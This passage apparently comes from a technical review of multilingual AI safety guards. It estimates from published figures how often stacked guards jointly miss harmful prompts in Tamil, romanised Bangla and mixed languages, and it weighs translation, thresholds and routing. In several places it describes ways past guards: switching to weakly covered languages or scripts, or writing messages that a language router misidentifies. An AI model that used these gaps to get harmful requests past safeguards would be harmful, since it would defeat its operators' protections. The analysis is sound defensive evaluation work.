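| Ministral, both | 83.4 | 73.9 | 77.3 |

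Guards trained on translations score 20 points higher on PolyGuardPrompts than those trained on real conversations, but PolyGuardPrompts is itself a translation of test data from the same English source. On the other two test sets, guards trained on real conversations do at least as well with less than a third as many examples. The exception is the smallest base model, which does worse on all three when trained only on real conversations. Training on translations can therefore make a guard look better on a translated test than it would be in use.

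Bad translations don't appear to be the main problem, at least in PolyGuard's languages. When Kumar and colleagues removed the low-quality ones, one of the two larger guards improved and the other got worse. People they hired to check 50 examples per language gave the translations an average score of 81 out of 100, and their majority verdicts on whether a text was harmful were almost always the same for the original and the translation. Individual checkers agreed only moderately with each other, so the labels may be a larger source of error.

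CultureGuard, IndicGuard and CREST all use training data derived from Aegis 2.0. Guards that share a translated dataset or a base model may inherit the same gap.

### Harms that an English list leaves out

Joshi and colleagues regard cultural context as central to what counts as harmful. They note that building a dataset that reflects it normally requires expert annotators from each region, which is expensive, so they used language models instead. One model picked out English examples tied to a particular culture, and another rewrote them for the target culture, changing names, festivals, food and other references. For India, for example, the second model changed a request for jokes about Jews to a request for jokes about Sikhs.

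This step raised the guard's average F1 from 81.7 to 82.8. On the culturally adapted prompts in the team's own test, F1 rose from 93.0 to 94.8. PolyGuard, which was trained without cultural adaptation, scored 95.1 on the same prompts.

The gain is small, but the experiment couldn't have detected a harm missing from the English list. Joshi and colleagues started from English examples, left the categories unchanged, and kept a rewritten example only if a panel of four models gave it the same label as the original. They acknowledge that this method may miss harms specific to a culture.

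*IndicGuard* includes similar material, such as a Marathi prompt that asks for help with an essay supporting British rule in India and is labeled "unsafe" under identity hate. Bramhecha and colleagues report an ablation, which usually means removing parts of the training to see what each contributes, but theirs mostly compares one guard's scores on different kinds of test prompts. When they did change the training data, by adding culturally adapted examples, F1 on prompts in each of the 11 languages fell by less than a point.

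In the test reported in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a benchmark for Southeast Asia, prompting models to consider local culture clearly helped only the one pretrained on text from the region. Such prompts may draw out cultural knowledge that a model already has, but they can't supply knowledge that was missing from its pretraining.

### Training on one written form of Bangla

Labels seem to carry over between related languages more easily than between two written forms of Bangla. For their own classifier, Kabir and colleagues fine-tuned MuRIL, a model for Indian languages with 237 million parameters. They scored it by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for their four labels. These are the results of changing the written forms in the training data:

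| Training data | Bangla script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 39.4 |
| Bangla script, romanised and code-mixed | 87.8 | 84.4 |

The base model and the underlying prompts are the same in both rows. Training on all three forms triples the number of texts but barely changes the score on Bangla script, so the 45-point improvement on romanised text must come mainly from labelled examples in mixed or Latin script. MuRIL's pretraining had already included texts paired with their Latin-script versions, but that evidently wasn't enough for the classifier to apply what it had learned in one script to the other.

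The classifier's miss rates of 1 percent or less should be treated with more caution. Kabir and colleagues kept duplicates and parallel versions of a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the classifier hadn't simply memorised the test prompts. But the training and test data come from the same six datasets, and most of the safe test prompts are the templated product complaints. A rule that labelled those complaints safe and everything else unsafe would miss no harmful prompts and would wrongly flag only the other 122 safe prompts, about 17 percent of the safe prompts in the test data.

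The four labels are also unevenly spread across the datasets. Always choosing the most common label in a test prompt's source dataset would be right 63 percent of the time. In Bangla script, the best of the six general language models was right 52 percent of the time and the trained classifier 89 percent. The classifier must have learned more than which dataset each prompt came from, but familiarity with the datasets may explain much of its lead over models that had never seen them.

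Such shortcuts could also affect the experiment with written forms. If the classifier trained on Bangla script relied on the wording of the complaint templates, romanising them would remove that clue, and its score would fall even if it could read romanised Bangla reasonably well. The experiment is a strong reason to include romanised examples in training, but it doesn't show that a classifier trained this way would miss only 1 percent of what real users write.

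### General weakness and language-specific loss

A system can also do badly in Swahili because it does badly everywhere. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, try to separate the two for chat models. They sent the MultiJail prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of models from five families, with ten attempts at each prompt, and used GPT-5.2 to judge whether the answers were safe. They then fitted this formula for the probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L*:

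P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. θ is the model's general level of safety, and δ is its adjustment for the language. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. α sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so their values for every other language are relative to English.

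Models were not consistently less safe in lower-resource languages. For 22 of the 61 configurations, the failure rate was highest in English. Models in xAI's Grok family gave unsafe answers to 35.2 percent of English prompts and 18.8 percent of Bangla ones, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to poor overall safety in some Grok versions. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the usual explanation. Translation quality accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of its most extreme values.

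This analysis describes patterns in finished models without changing their training data, so it can't show that a shortage of Swahili text caused the failures. The results for English also may not apply to guards. Misunderstanding a harmful request can make a chat model look safe, as it did for Command A+ with romanised Bangla, but it may lead a guard to let the request through.

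## What a second vendor adds where guards are weak

Two searches of recent preprints found no study that reports, for each language, which harmful messages several guards all miss or how many a combination of guards catches. According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, nobody had measured whether any pair of safeguards fails on different inputs, even though stacking them is standard advice. The stack tested in that paper has seven parts, but only one is a guard model, and the results aren't split by language. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), 366 to 568 harmful requests got past both Llama Guard 3 and a monitor that reads the model's internal activity, depending on the language model under test, but these counts aren't split by language either.

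Joint miss rates by language therefore have to be calculated from the published rates of single guards. All the joint rates below are either limits or estimates that assume the guards err independently.

### Three guards in Tamil

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 guards on RabakBench, a set of 1,341 texts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Each text has the same label in all four languages, and 76.6 percent of the texts are unsafe. Most of the Singlish texts come from local web forums, some of them reworded as instructions. Language models generated the other 22 percent to fool five existing guards, including Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Llama Guard 3.

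The paper gives F1 for each guard and language. Recall, R, follows from F1 and precision, P:

R = P·F1 / (2P − F1)

In Tamil, F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 was 0.57 for Bedrock Guardrails, 1.03 for Perspective and 2.32 for WildGuard. Chua and colleagues don't report precision by language, but it hardly affects estimates of recall when F1 is this close to zero. WildGuard's recall is about 1.2 percent whether its precision was 100 percent or 77. Perspective's recall is about 0.5 percent and Bedrock's 0.3. Even if no two of these guards caught the same text, together they would catch only about 2 percent of the unsafe Tamil texts, or 20 out of roughly 1,027.

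The same three guards look more useful in Singlish, where recall is at least 50 percent for Bedrock, 23 percent for Perspective and 65 percent for WildGuard. If those were the exact rates and the errors were independent, their combined recall would be 87 percent. An operator who tested the combination only on Singlish would not discover its weakness in Tamil.

Each guard applied the same policy to the same texts in every language, so differences in policy can't explain the drop. Translation quality may explain part of it, since annotators rated the Tamil translations 2.49 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.83 for Chinese and 4.09 for Malay. Bedrock's Tamil score probably also reflects the use of its Classic tier, which covers only English, French and Spanish. The team used default settings, and Bedrock scored only 0.59 in Chinese too. The Standard tier might do much better.

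### Adding a guard that works in Tamil

Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 83.3 in Tamil. Precision matters much more at this level, so F1 gives only a range for recall. With *f* for the false-positive rate and *u* for the unsafe share of the texts,

R = F1/(2 − F1) × (1 + f(1 − u)/u)

F1 alone can't rule out heavy over-flagging on RabakBench, because a guard that flagged every text would have an F1 of 86.7. Given its F1, Qwen3Guard's recall could be anywhere from 71 percent, if it flagged none of the safe texts, to 93 percent, if it flagged all of them.

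Whatever the exact figure, the other three guards can add only about 2 percentage points to it. The combination has four suppliers, but in Tamil it would depend almost entirely on Qwen3Guard. The operator would also have to accept any false alarms the other three raise.

The table shows, in percent, the lowest recall consistent with each published F1. These figures are exact if the guard flagged no safe texts. Real recall could be up to 1.31 times as high.

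| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails | 50 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Perspective | 23 | 34 | 14 | 0.5 |
| WildGuard | 65 | 52 | 24 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43 | 37 | 49 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 69 | 76 | 69 | 62 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 65 | 70 | 73 | 71 |

The benefit of adding a second guard is much less certain when both are strong. If the Tamil figures are exact, Qwen3Guard misses 29 percent of the unsafe texts and gpt-oss-safeguard misses 38 percent. The share that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 29 percent, and would be 11 percent if their errors were independent. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard could therefore catch all of Qwen3Guard's misses or none of them, and finding out how many requires both guards' verdicts on each text.

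This pair could also raise many false alarms. Chua and colleagues used Qwen3Guard's stricter mode, which counts its "controversial" label as unsafe. *Exstill* (2026), which presents a competing guard, reports that two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 17.8 and 29.2 percent of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A combination flags at least as many prompts as whichever of its guards flags more.

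### Guards with different weak languages

WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 complement each other better than their average scores suggest. WildGuard does best in Singlish and catches almost nothing in Tamil, where Llama Guard 4 has its highest score. If harmful traffic were split equally among the four languages and the recall figures in the table were exact, WildGuard alone would catch 36 percent of it and Llama Guard 4 alone would catch 47 percent. Together they would catch at least 56 percent, because in each language the pair does no worse than its better member. If their errors were also independent within each language, they would catch 68 percent.

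Bedrock Guardrails would add little to WildGuard on this test. Its recall is lower than WildGuard's in all four languages, so the pair is guaranteed to catch only the 36 percent that WildGuard catches alone. If their errors were independent, the pair would catch 42 percent. About two thirds of that gain would come from Singlish and most of the rest from Malay, with almost none from Chinese or Tamil.

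This is an example of the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller's model allows. Multiplying the overall miss rates of WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 gives a joint miss rate of 34.0 percent, but multiplying them within each language and then averaging gives 32.3 percent. The difference is small, but the practical benefit in Tamil is large if Llama Guard 4 can distinguish harmful Tamil from harmless Tamil. Its higher F1 in Tamil could partly come from flagging more of everything, as Llama Guard 3 did with romanised Bangla.

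### Romanised Bangla

The figures from Kabir and colleagues allow firmer calculations because they include false positives and come from running all the guards on the same prompts. The table gives the ranges, in percent, for two and three guards.

| Guards | Written form | Joint misses, lowest | Joint misses, independent | Joint misses, highest | False positives, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
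| PolyGuard and IndicGuard | Bangla script | 0 | 9.9 | 30.3 | 12.7 |
| PolyGuard and IndicGuard | Romanised | 23.3 | 38.0 | 60.4 | 10.0 |
| The same two and Llama Guard 3 | Bangla script | 0 | 5.7 | 30.3 | 13.5 |
| The same two and Llama Guard 3 | Romanised | 0 | 19.7 | 51.8 | 27.8 |

Romanisation roughly doubles each guard's miss rate, so if the two guards' errors are independent, it nearly quadruples the rate at which both miss the same prompt. A pair that lets through one in ten harmful prompts written in Bangla script would let through almost four in ten written in Latin letters.

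The true figure for the romanised prompts is probably above 38.0 percent. It would be 43 percent with a correlation of 0.21 and 47 percent with a correlation of 0.39, the averages found among language models acting as judges. Those judges weren't guards and didn't read Bangla, so these estimates only indicate how much a moderate correlation would matter.

Calculating the limits separately for each severity group narrows the range for the joint miss rate slightly, to between 24.8 and 60.2 percent. Both guards do much worse on offensive and harmful prompts than on severe ones, but this accounts for only about one percentage point of overlap, since multiplying their miss rates within each group gives 39.1 percent instead of 38.0. For all three guards, the minimum rises from zero to 2.6 percent, because their detection rates on the 314 romanised offensive prompts add up to only 88.6 percent,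 so at least 36 of those prompts must get past all three.

If an operator doesn't want to block offensive prompts, only the harmful and severe ones matter, and PolyGuard and IndicGuard both miss between 20 and 57 percent of those. For severe prompts alone, the range is 0 to 44.5 percent, and the figure would be 22.9 percent if their misses were independent. The published rates are therefore not enough to determine whether the pair protects well against the most dangerous requests.

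On the romanised harmful and severe prompts, PolyGuard lowered the language models' average rate of harmful answers from 34.0 to 22.5 percent, and IndicGuard lowered it to 22.6. Running both would lower the average to between 11.1 percent, if they never prevented the same harmful answer, and 22.5 percent, if the answers they prevented overlapped as much as possible.

### Toxic remarks and mixed-language prompts

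Recall figures in *SingGuard* imply that at least 43.6 percent of the toxic prompts in RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic remarks, get past both Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma-9B. That share would be about 52 percent if the two guards' misses were independent, and it could be as high as about 71 percent. Many of these misses may reflect narrow policies rather than weak language skills. Both guards flag sparingly, so the pair would wrongly flag at most about 6 percent of the safe prompts. Qwen3Guard in strict mode catches more toxic prompts alone than the pair could even if their catches never overlapped, but it wrongly flags 29 percent of the safe prompts.

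An operator who chooses a second guard based on tests with ordinary multilingual prompts can also pick the wrong one for mixed-language traffic. Zhao and colleagues ran the same guards on MultiJail and on CSRT, a set of prompts that switch between languages. For an operator who already uses OpenAI's moderation service, Qwen3Guard-8B and PolyGuard look almost equal as a second guard on MultiJail, with recall of about 63 and 64 percent.

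On CSRT, the F1 scores are 0.58 for OpenAI's service, 0.56 for Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for PolyGuard. If every CSRT prompt is unsafe, these scores imply recall of about 41, 39 and 68 percent. At least 20 percent of the prompts would then get past both OpenAI's service and Qwen3Guard, and about 36 percent would if their errors were independent. Pairing OpenAI's service with PolyGuard instead could lower that share to as little as zero, or to about 19 percent with independent errors. Choosing PolyGuard over Qwen3Guard could therefore roughly halve the misses on CSRT, though the choice hardly matters on the other set.

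### Extra catches and extra false alarms

If an operator combines guards from different vendors and blocks whatever any of them flags, the combination can't miss more harmful messages than its best member, even if the guards' errors are correlated. The best member can differ by language, which helps when the operator can't predict how users will write. For example, PolyGuard catches more unsafe prompts than Llama Guard 3 in Bangla script, while Llama Guard 3 catches more in Latin letters. Correlated errors reduce the gain, but the second guard still helps as long as it catches anything that the first misses.

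Under the same rule, adding a guard can never reduce false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10,000 romanised Bangla messages, 100 of them harmful, and the guards make independent errors at the rates found in Kabir and colleagues' test. PolyGuard alone would stop about 40 harmful messages. Adding IndicGuard would stop 22 more but also block about 440 more harmless messages, or 20 false alarms for each extra catch. Adding Llama Guard 3 as well would stop another 18 harmful messages but block about 1,760 more harmless ones, or nearly 100 for each extra catch.

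These ratios are rough, since most of the safe prompts in that test were complaints to online shops. Still, they show that adding a third guard can wrongly flag many more safe messages than adding the second did, while catching nearly as many additional harmful ones.

Adding a second guard can also block more offensive prompts, which Kabir and colleagues think an assistant should normally answer. In Bangla script, PolyGuard blocked 62.1 percent of these prompts and IndicGuard blocked 63.1 percent. Running both would block at least 63.1 percent, and about 86 percent if their decisions were independent. On romanised prompts, each blocked just under 30 percent, and together they would block about 50 percent if their decisions were independent. An operator has to decide whether these blocks count as successes or errors before evaluating a second guard, because that choice can reverse the conclusion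 about whether to add one.

Calculations based on single guards may also understate the false alarms of a combined system. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports a stack that refused 83 percent of harmless prompts, when the rates for its individual components implied 60 percent. Some of those components changed the prompt or the way the language model answered, which ordinary guards don't do, so the gap may be smaller for two guards reading the same text. The result is still a good reason to measure false alarms on the complete system.

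The other danger is that an operator will rely on the second guard as a backup because of English results. Two guards that together catch nearly everything in English may both fail on most messages in another language, and English results don't show how often they fail together there. Adding a second vendor could then do harm indirectly, if the operator treats it as a reason not to test the languages that users write in.

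### A measurement that would settle it

For a particular service, the deciding test would run every candidate guard on the same messages in each language and written form, and count the harmful ones that all of them miss. People should have written the messages themselves, in their normal spelling and mix of languages. The text has to be identical for every guard, because if one misses a request in Bangla script and another misses it in Latin letters, neither version has been shown to get past both.

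Native speakers need to label the messages, including borderline ones, under the operator's own policy. RabakBench shows how easily labels can become inconsistent. Chua and colleagues describe a Singlish phrase about jumping onto a train track as a common expression of frustration that most guards wrongly flag as self-harm. Yet their instructions to the language models that labelled the data give a very similar sentence as an example of self-harm. Whether a guard is right about such a phrase could therefore depend on which of the two standards is used.

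The comparison should also hold the combined false-positive rate fixed, because a second guard can appear to help simply by making the system block more of everything. The tester could set aside some safe messages in each language and adjust the thresholds until the combination flags, say, 2 percent of them. The baseline is the first guard adjusted to flag 2 percent by itself. The second guard is worth adding if the combination misses clearly fewer harmful messages than that baseline.

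Suppose the first guard catches 50 percent of harmful messages with a 2 percent false-positive rate, and adding a second vendor's guard raises those figures to 60 percent and 5 percent. If the first guard alone could reach the same figures with a lower threshold, the second guard adds nothing over making that change.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* follows much of this approach, comparing monitors at a matched false-positive rate, although it leaves Llama Guard 3 at its default verdict. Some guards return only a label, so a tester can't adjust them. The tester then has to either set the adjustable guards to match the fixed guard's false-positive rate or report joint misses and false positives side by side.

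Thresholds also need local data. Each adjustable component in the seven-part stack was set to block 1 percent of 805 general instructions, but the components blocked other harmless texts at different rates. A threshold chosen on English customer questions could easily give a different false-positive rate on questions in romanised Bangla.

It takes about 1,000 harmful messages in each language to estimate a joint miss rate near 40 percent to within 3 percentage points, and about 3,000 safe messages to estimate a false-positive rate of 2 percent to within half a point. Both figures assume the messages are a random sample of the service's traffic. Harmful messages are usually rare, so collecting 1,000 of them in a language with few users may be the hardest part.

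### What the released files allow

Kabir and colleagues say they have released their data and all model outputs. If those outputs include the guards' verdicts on each prompt, anyone can replace the range of 23.3 to 60.4 percent with an exact count. If they don't, anyone could get the verdicts by running the three guards, which are all open, on the 6,147 test prompts. Comparing the guards at the same false-positive rate would require a new run either way, because the team recorded safe-or-unsafe decisions rather than scores.

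Chua and colleagues released their dataset and evaluation code, but they don't promise to release the guards' individual verdicts. A tester could rerun the open guards and pay to send the texts to the hosted services. Those services may have changed since the original test, so the new results might not explain the old scores. Leaving out the 293 texts generated to fool particular guards would also be sensible, since they make the targeted guards look worse than the others.

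Neither dataset would fully settle the question for a real service. The romanised Bangla and the Tamil are both machine-made. RabakBench's 553 original forum comments are closer to what people write, but they are only in Singlish. BanglaShield's test set has only 108 prompts from BanglaSafe, its source of prompts about local crimes, and a joint miss rate measured on so few prompts could be off by about 9 percentage points either way.

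## Translation, thresholds and language-specific guards as alternatives

A second vendor's guard adds little in a language that both guards handle badly, so an operator may do better to translate messages into English, lower the threshold for blocking, or send each message to a guard built for its language. If none of these works, the remaining choices are human review and not serving the language.

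### Translating into English first

*X-Guard* (2025) describes a guard that identifies a message's language, translates the message into English, and classifies the translation with a language model of about 3 billion parameters. Its developers, Upadhayay and Behzadan, fine-tuned mBART-50, which originally covered 50 languages, to do the translation. The classifier then only has to recognise harm in English, where labelled data are plentiful.

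X-Guard labelled 97.2 percent of English texts correctly, but only 70.4 percent of about 65,000 texts in 132 languages, where it missed 35 percent of the unsafe ones. Upadhayay and Behzadan attribute the low scores to failed translations. The guard did better on prompts that mix languages, labelling 83 percent correctly, perhaps because part of each prompt was in a language that the translator handles well.

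Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested X-Guard independently, in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Their general prompts come from existing English safety datasets. Their local prompts, which they call "in-the-wild", are ones that native speakers wrote about topics in their own countries. These are AUPRC scores, multiplied by 100:

| Guard | General, English | General, regional languages | Local, English | Local, regional languages |
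|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Guard | 84.0 | 80.7 | 97.0 | 86.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 | 95.3 | 86.4 |
| PolyGuard (Ministral) | 93.0 | 88.3 | 98.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 94.1 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 95.3 |

On the general prompts, X-Guard loses 3.3 points outside English, less than the average of 5.7 for all the models tested. On the local prompts it loses 10.9, more than the average of 6.1. The general prompts began as Google translations from English, which annotators then edited, so they may be easy to translate back into something like the original. A translator has more chances to make mistakes with text that people wrote in their own language. X-Guard scores 97.0 on the English versions of the local prompts, so its classifier has little trouble recognizing the harms in English.

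PolyGuard, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard classify the original text, and all three beat X-Guard, which translates first, in the regional languages. But X-Guard's classifier also trails them by about 10 points on general English prompts, although Upadhayay and Behzadan had found it ahead of Llama Guard 3 in English. The table therefore can't show whether translating first would help or hurt any of the other guards.

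*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a paper from Meta, comes closer to answering that question, though for toxicity classifiers rather than guard models. The researchers gathered human-written texts in 17 languages, labeled by human annotators. They either classified each text directly or translated it into English and used an English classifier. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one.

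Translating text before classifying it worked better than classifying it directly in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifiers were trained on a different kind of text from the test data. This comparison uses the best result for each method, which favours translation because it had more combinations of models. With a fixed classifier, translation still did better in 12 languages. It did better in only three of the seven languages where a direct classifier was trained on the same kind of text as the test data.

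Translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translations, so it tends to help least in the languages that need it most. Its benefit also depends on the model that classifies the original text. With Llama 3.1 8B as the classifier, translating the texts first gave better results in six of seven low-resource languages.

Language models used for translation may refuse to translate toxic text. The English classifier then receives the refusal instead of the message and labels it non-toxic. Fine-tuning Llama for translation reduced refusals in every language. Human annotators checked a sample of the previously refused texts and found that the fine-tuned model had translated all of them. However, detection improved in only 11 of the 17 languages, mostly high-resource ones.

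A translator that doesn't refuse a toxic text can still make it milder. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) report in *LIONGUARD 2* that their guard's F1 fell when they added training comments that GPT-4o mini had translated into Malay and Tamil. After reading some of the translations, they suspected that GPT-4o mini had lost the toxicity or misunderstood the context. The same could happen when a model translates into English.

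### Guards that share a translator

*Sentra-Guard* (2025) describes another guard that translates non-English prompts into English before checking them. If an operator ran it alongside X-Guard and both used the same translation service, the same bad translation could cause both to fail.

Let *t* be the share of harmful messages that look harmless after translation, and let m1 and m2 be the two guards' miss rates on the remaining messages. If both guards miss every spoiled message and their other errors are independent,

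joint miss rate = t + (1 − t)·m1·m2

If two guards read the same translation, which hides the harm in 20 percent of harmful messages, and each independently misses 10 percent of the rest, then each guard misses 28 percent overall. Both miss the same message in 20.8 percent of cases, while multiplying their individual miss rates would predict only about 8 percent. Better classifiers could bring the joint miss rate no lower than 20 percent.

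It is safer to have one guard check the original message and another check the translation. The first guard can then catch a harmful message that was mistranslated, as long as it handles the original language reasonably well. Using both guards also increases false alarms.

### Lowering the threshold

Many evaluations treat a text as unsafe when the guard's score for it exceeds 0.5. Tasawong and colleagues tried other thresholds for ShieldGemma-9B and Llama Guard 3 and found that F1 was highest near 0.1. An operator can lower the threshold without buying or training anything, provided the guard returns a score.

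Changing the threshold doesn't change how the guard ranks messages. Suppose a guard gives harmful Bangla messages scores around 0.3 and harmless ones scores around 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 misses all the harmful messages, while 0.1 catches nearly all of them with few false alarms. If the scores for both kinds were instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.1 would flag three quarters of the harmful messages and three quarters of the harmless ones.

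Llama Guard 3 has an AUPRC of 90.4 on general prompts and 95.7 on local ones. Random scores would get about 50, since about half of the prompts in each set are harmful. The results suggest that the guard still mostly ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones when the language changes, so a lower threshold could catch some of the harmful prompts it misses in these sets.

Adjusting the threshold would help less with another set of prompts, which ask for content encouraging things people shouldn't do in a particular country. Llama Guard 3 scores only 56.7 on this set in English and 47.4 in the regional languages. Part of the difference from the other sets comes from the labels, because Tasawong and colleagues count "sensitive" prompts as safe. But the models whose scores they examined often rated sensitive prompts as clearly safe or clearly harmful, and a small change in the threshold has little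 effect on scores that far from the middle.

The threshold with the highest F1 on a test can also be a poor choice in use, as this invented example shows:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| F1 if half of messages are harmful | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| F1 if 1 percent are harmful | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The lower threshold looks better on a balanced test but worse on traffic where harm is rare. If 100 of 10,000 messages were harmful, it would stop 20 more harmful messages but also block 990 more harmless ones. An operator might accept that trade-off for requests about weapons, but probably not for insults.

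Some guards block more harmless actions outside English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested guards that approve or block each step an AI agent proposes, such as sending an email. They translated only the user's request and kept the proposed step the same. Nemotron Nano 9B's attack detection rate was 7.4 percentage points lower in Amharic than in English, while Nemotron 3.5 30B's rate of blocking harmless steps was 5.0 points higher. Lowering the threshold for blocking might help the smaller model catch more attacks, but it would make the larger one block even more harmless steps.

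Raising the threshold didn't make verdicts more consistent. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger blocked only the steps with the maximum score, translation changed even more verdicts from the guards that were already sensitive to it. They didn't test a separate threshold for each language, or translation into English, and call both "untested candidates" for reducing unnecessary blocks. Separate thresholds would require labelled messages in each language and a reliable way to identify a message's language.

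### A guard built for Singapore

LionGuard 2 is a guard from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, and a small classifier uses them to score the text for overall safety and for six kinds of harm. Only the classifier needs training, which takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor. Tan and colleagues trained it on 26,207 texts, of which 20,333 were comments from Singaporean forums. The labels came from three language models, chosen because they agreed best with six human annotators.

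Training on the local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets alone and 81.5 for both together. On RabakBench, the full guard had an F1 of 88.1 in Singlish, while the best of the other suppliers' guards, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, scored 69.6. The guard's F1 is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, because flagging every text in RabakBench would give about 86.7. Chua is a lead author of both the guard and the benchmark.

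LionGuard 2 is robust to misspellings. Random changes to letters, capitals and punctuation lowered its F1 in Singlish by 1.5 points, compared with nearly 12 for OpenAI's moderation service. It is much weaker in Tamil, where its F1 of 66.6 is below Llama Guard 4's 73.0 and the 73.4 of Google's Model Armor. Tan and colleagues found that every embedding model they tried did poorly in Tamil. A local classifier can therefore be weak in a language because the general model it is built on is weak there, and several local guards built on the same embeddings could share that weakness.

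On *SEA-SafeguardBench*, LionGuard 2's AUPRC falls from 85.6 in English to 72.7 in the regional languages on general prompts, and from 95.8 to 78.5 on local ones. Most of those languages, such as Thai, Burmese and Vietnamese, are outside its intended use. In the same languages, Qwen3Guard scores 90.6 on general prompts and 95.3 on local ones. An operator who chose LionGuard 2 for all of Southeast Asia because it does well on Singlish would get worse protection than from a general multilingual guard like Qwen3Guard.

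A local guard also has to cover the ways people write the local language. In experiments by Kabir and colleagues, a classifier trained only on romanised Bangla had a macro-F1 of 80.2 on romanised prompts but 44.7 on Bangla script, and one trained only on Bangla script failed on romanised prompts.

### Sending messages to the right guard

An operator who uses local guards for several languages needs a router, a program that identifies each message's language and picks the guard. Translation pipelines also need to identify the language. If a language identifier mistakes romanised Bangla for English, the message may skip translation or go to an English guard.

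*Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) measures how accurately systems identify languages from Dakshina, a dataset of South Asian text. Depending on the training data, accuracy ranged from 82.2 to 90.5 percent on naturally romanised text and from 87.2 to 93.1 percent on software-romanised text. Tests on software-romanised text therefore make the task look easier than it is, which is also a reason to be cautious about tests of guards on such text.

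Suppose the router sends a share *w* of harmful messages to a general guard by mistake. If these messages are no harder than the others,

miss rate = (1 − w)·(local guard's miss rate) + w·(general guard's miss rate)

If a local guard misses 10 percent of romanised Bangla and the general guard behind it misses 60 percent, the overall miss rate would be about 15 percent at the router's best accuracy on natural text and 19 percent at its worst. Both are far better than using the general guard alone. The benefit depends on having a good local guard, and an attacker could deliberately write messages that the router misidentifies.

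Short messages give the language identifier less evidence. The word "kal" can mean "tomorrow" or "yesterday" in both romanised Hindi and romanised Bangla, so it doesn't show which language a message is in. A mixed message has no single correct language, so even a perfect identifier would ignore part of it by assigning one label. Singlish can combine English, Chinese and Malay in one sentence, and a router that labels the sentence "English" could bypass the guard built for Singlish.

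*PolyRoute* (2026) tests a router that sorts requests by type rather than by language. A multilingual version was 16.1 points more accurate than an English-based one on text in native scripts, but 5.1 points less accurate on 156 romanised and mixed messages, though the second difference could be due to chance. The multilingual version did worst on Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters and digits), with 73 percent correct. Good results in native scripts are therefore not enough to trust a router with romanised text.

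Singapore's government avoids part of this problem by offering LionGuard 2 to services that need local safeguards. A service for Singaporeans can run it on every message without first identifying whether the message is in English, Malay or Singlish. A global service could choose a guard by the user's country, but it would then choose the wrong one for travellers and migrants. Running the local guard on all traffic as a second check avoids these routing errors but causes false alarms in languages the guard wasn't built for.

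### Human review and unsupported languages

Human reviewers can handle slang and mixed language that a classifier misclassifies, but they have the most to review in languages where the classifier is weakest. The system that Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tested sent reviewers more than four times as many posts in Tamil as in English. For every 10,000 posts, reviewing the selected ones at one minute each would take 23 hours in English and 106 in Tamil. Chatbot users also expect answers within seconds, so human review suits public posts or delayed actions better than live conversation.

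Qualified reviewers can be hard to find. Tasawong and colleagues left Laos, Cambodia, Brunei and East Timor out of their benchmark because they couldn't find annotators there who met their requirements. Reviewers who know the culture also disagree. Some of the Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others considered it unsafe. An operator therefore has to give reviewers a policy as well as the text.

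If no guard works in a language and reviewers aren't available, an operator can decline to answer messages in it. This would stop people from getting past the guard by translating harmful requests into that language. But refusing by language depends on the same language identification as routing, so the operator could miss romanised and mixed messages and mistakenly refuse messages in a supported language.

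If a system refuses Bangla, an attacker can switch to another language, but an ordinary speaker may not be able to. People who don't write English well would lose help with schoolwork, health or official forms, although nearly all their requests are harmless. Serving them with a weak guard is also a problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* points out that people can receive less protection when they ask in their own language, even if they aren't trying to get around the safeguards.

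An operator can restrict only the riskiest functions. A service might answer general questions in Bangla but stop an agent from sending messages or making payments until a guard has passed tests in that language. Bangla speakers would still get a poorer service, but they wouldn't lose it altogether.
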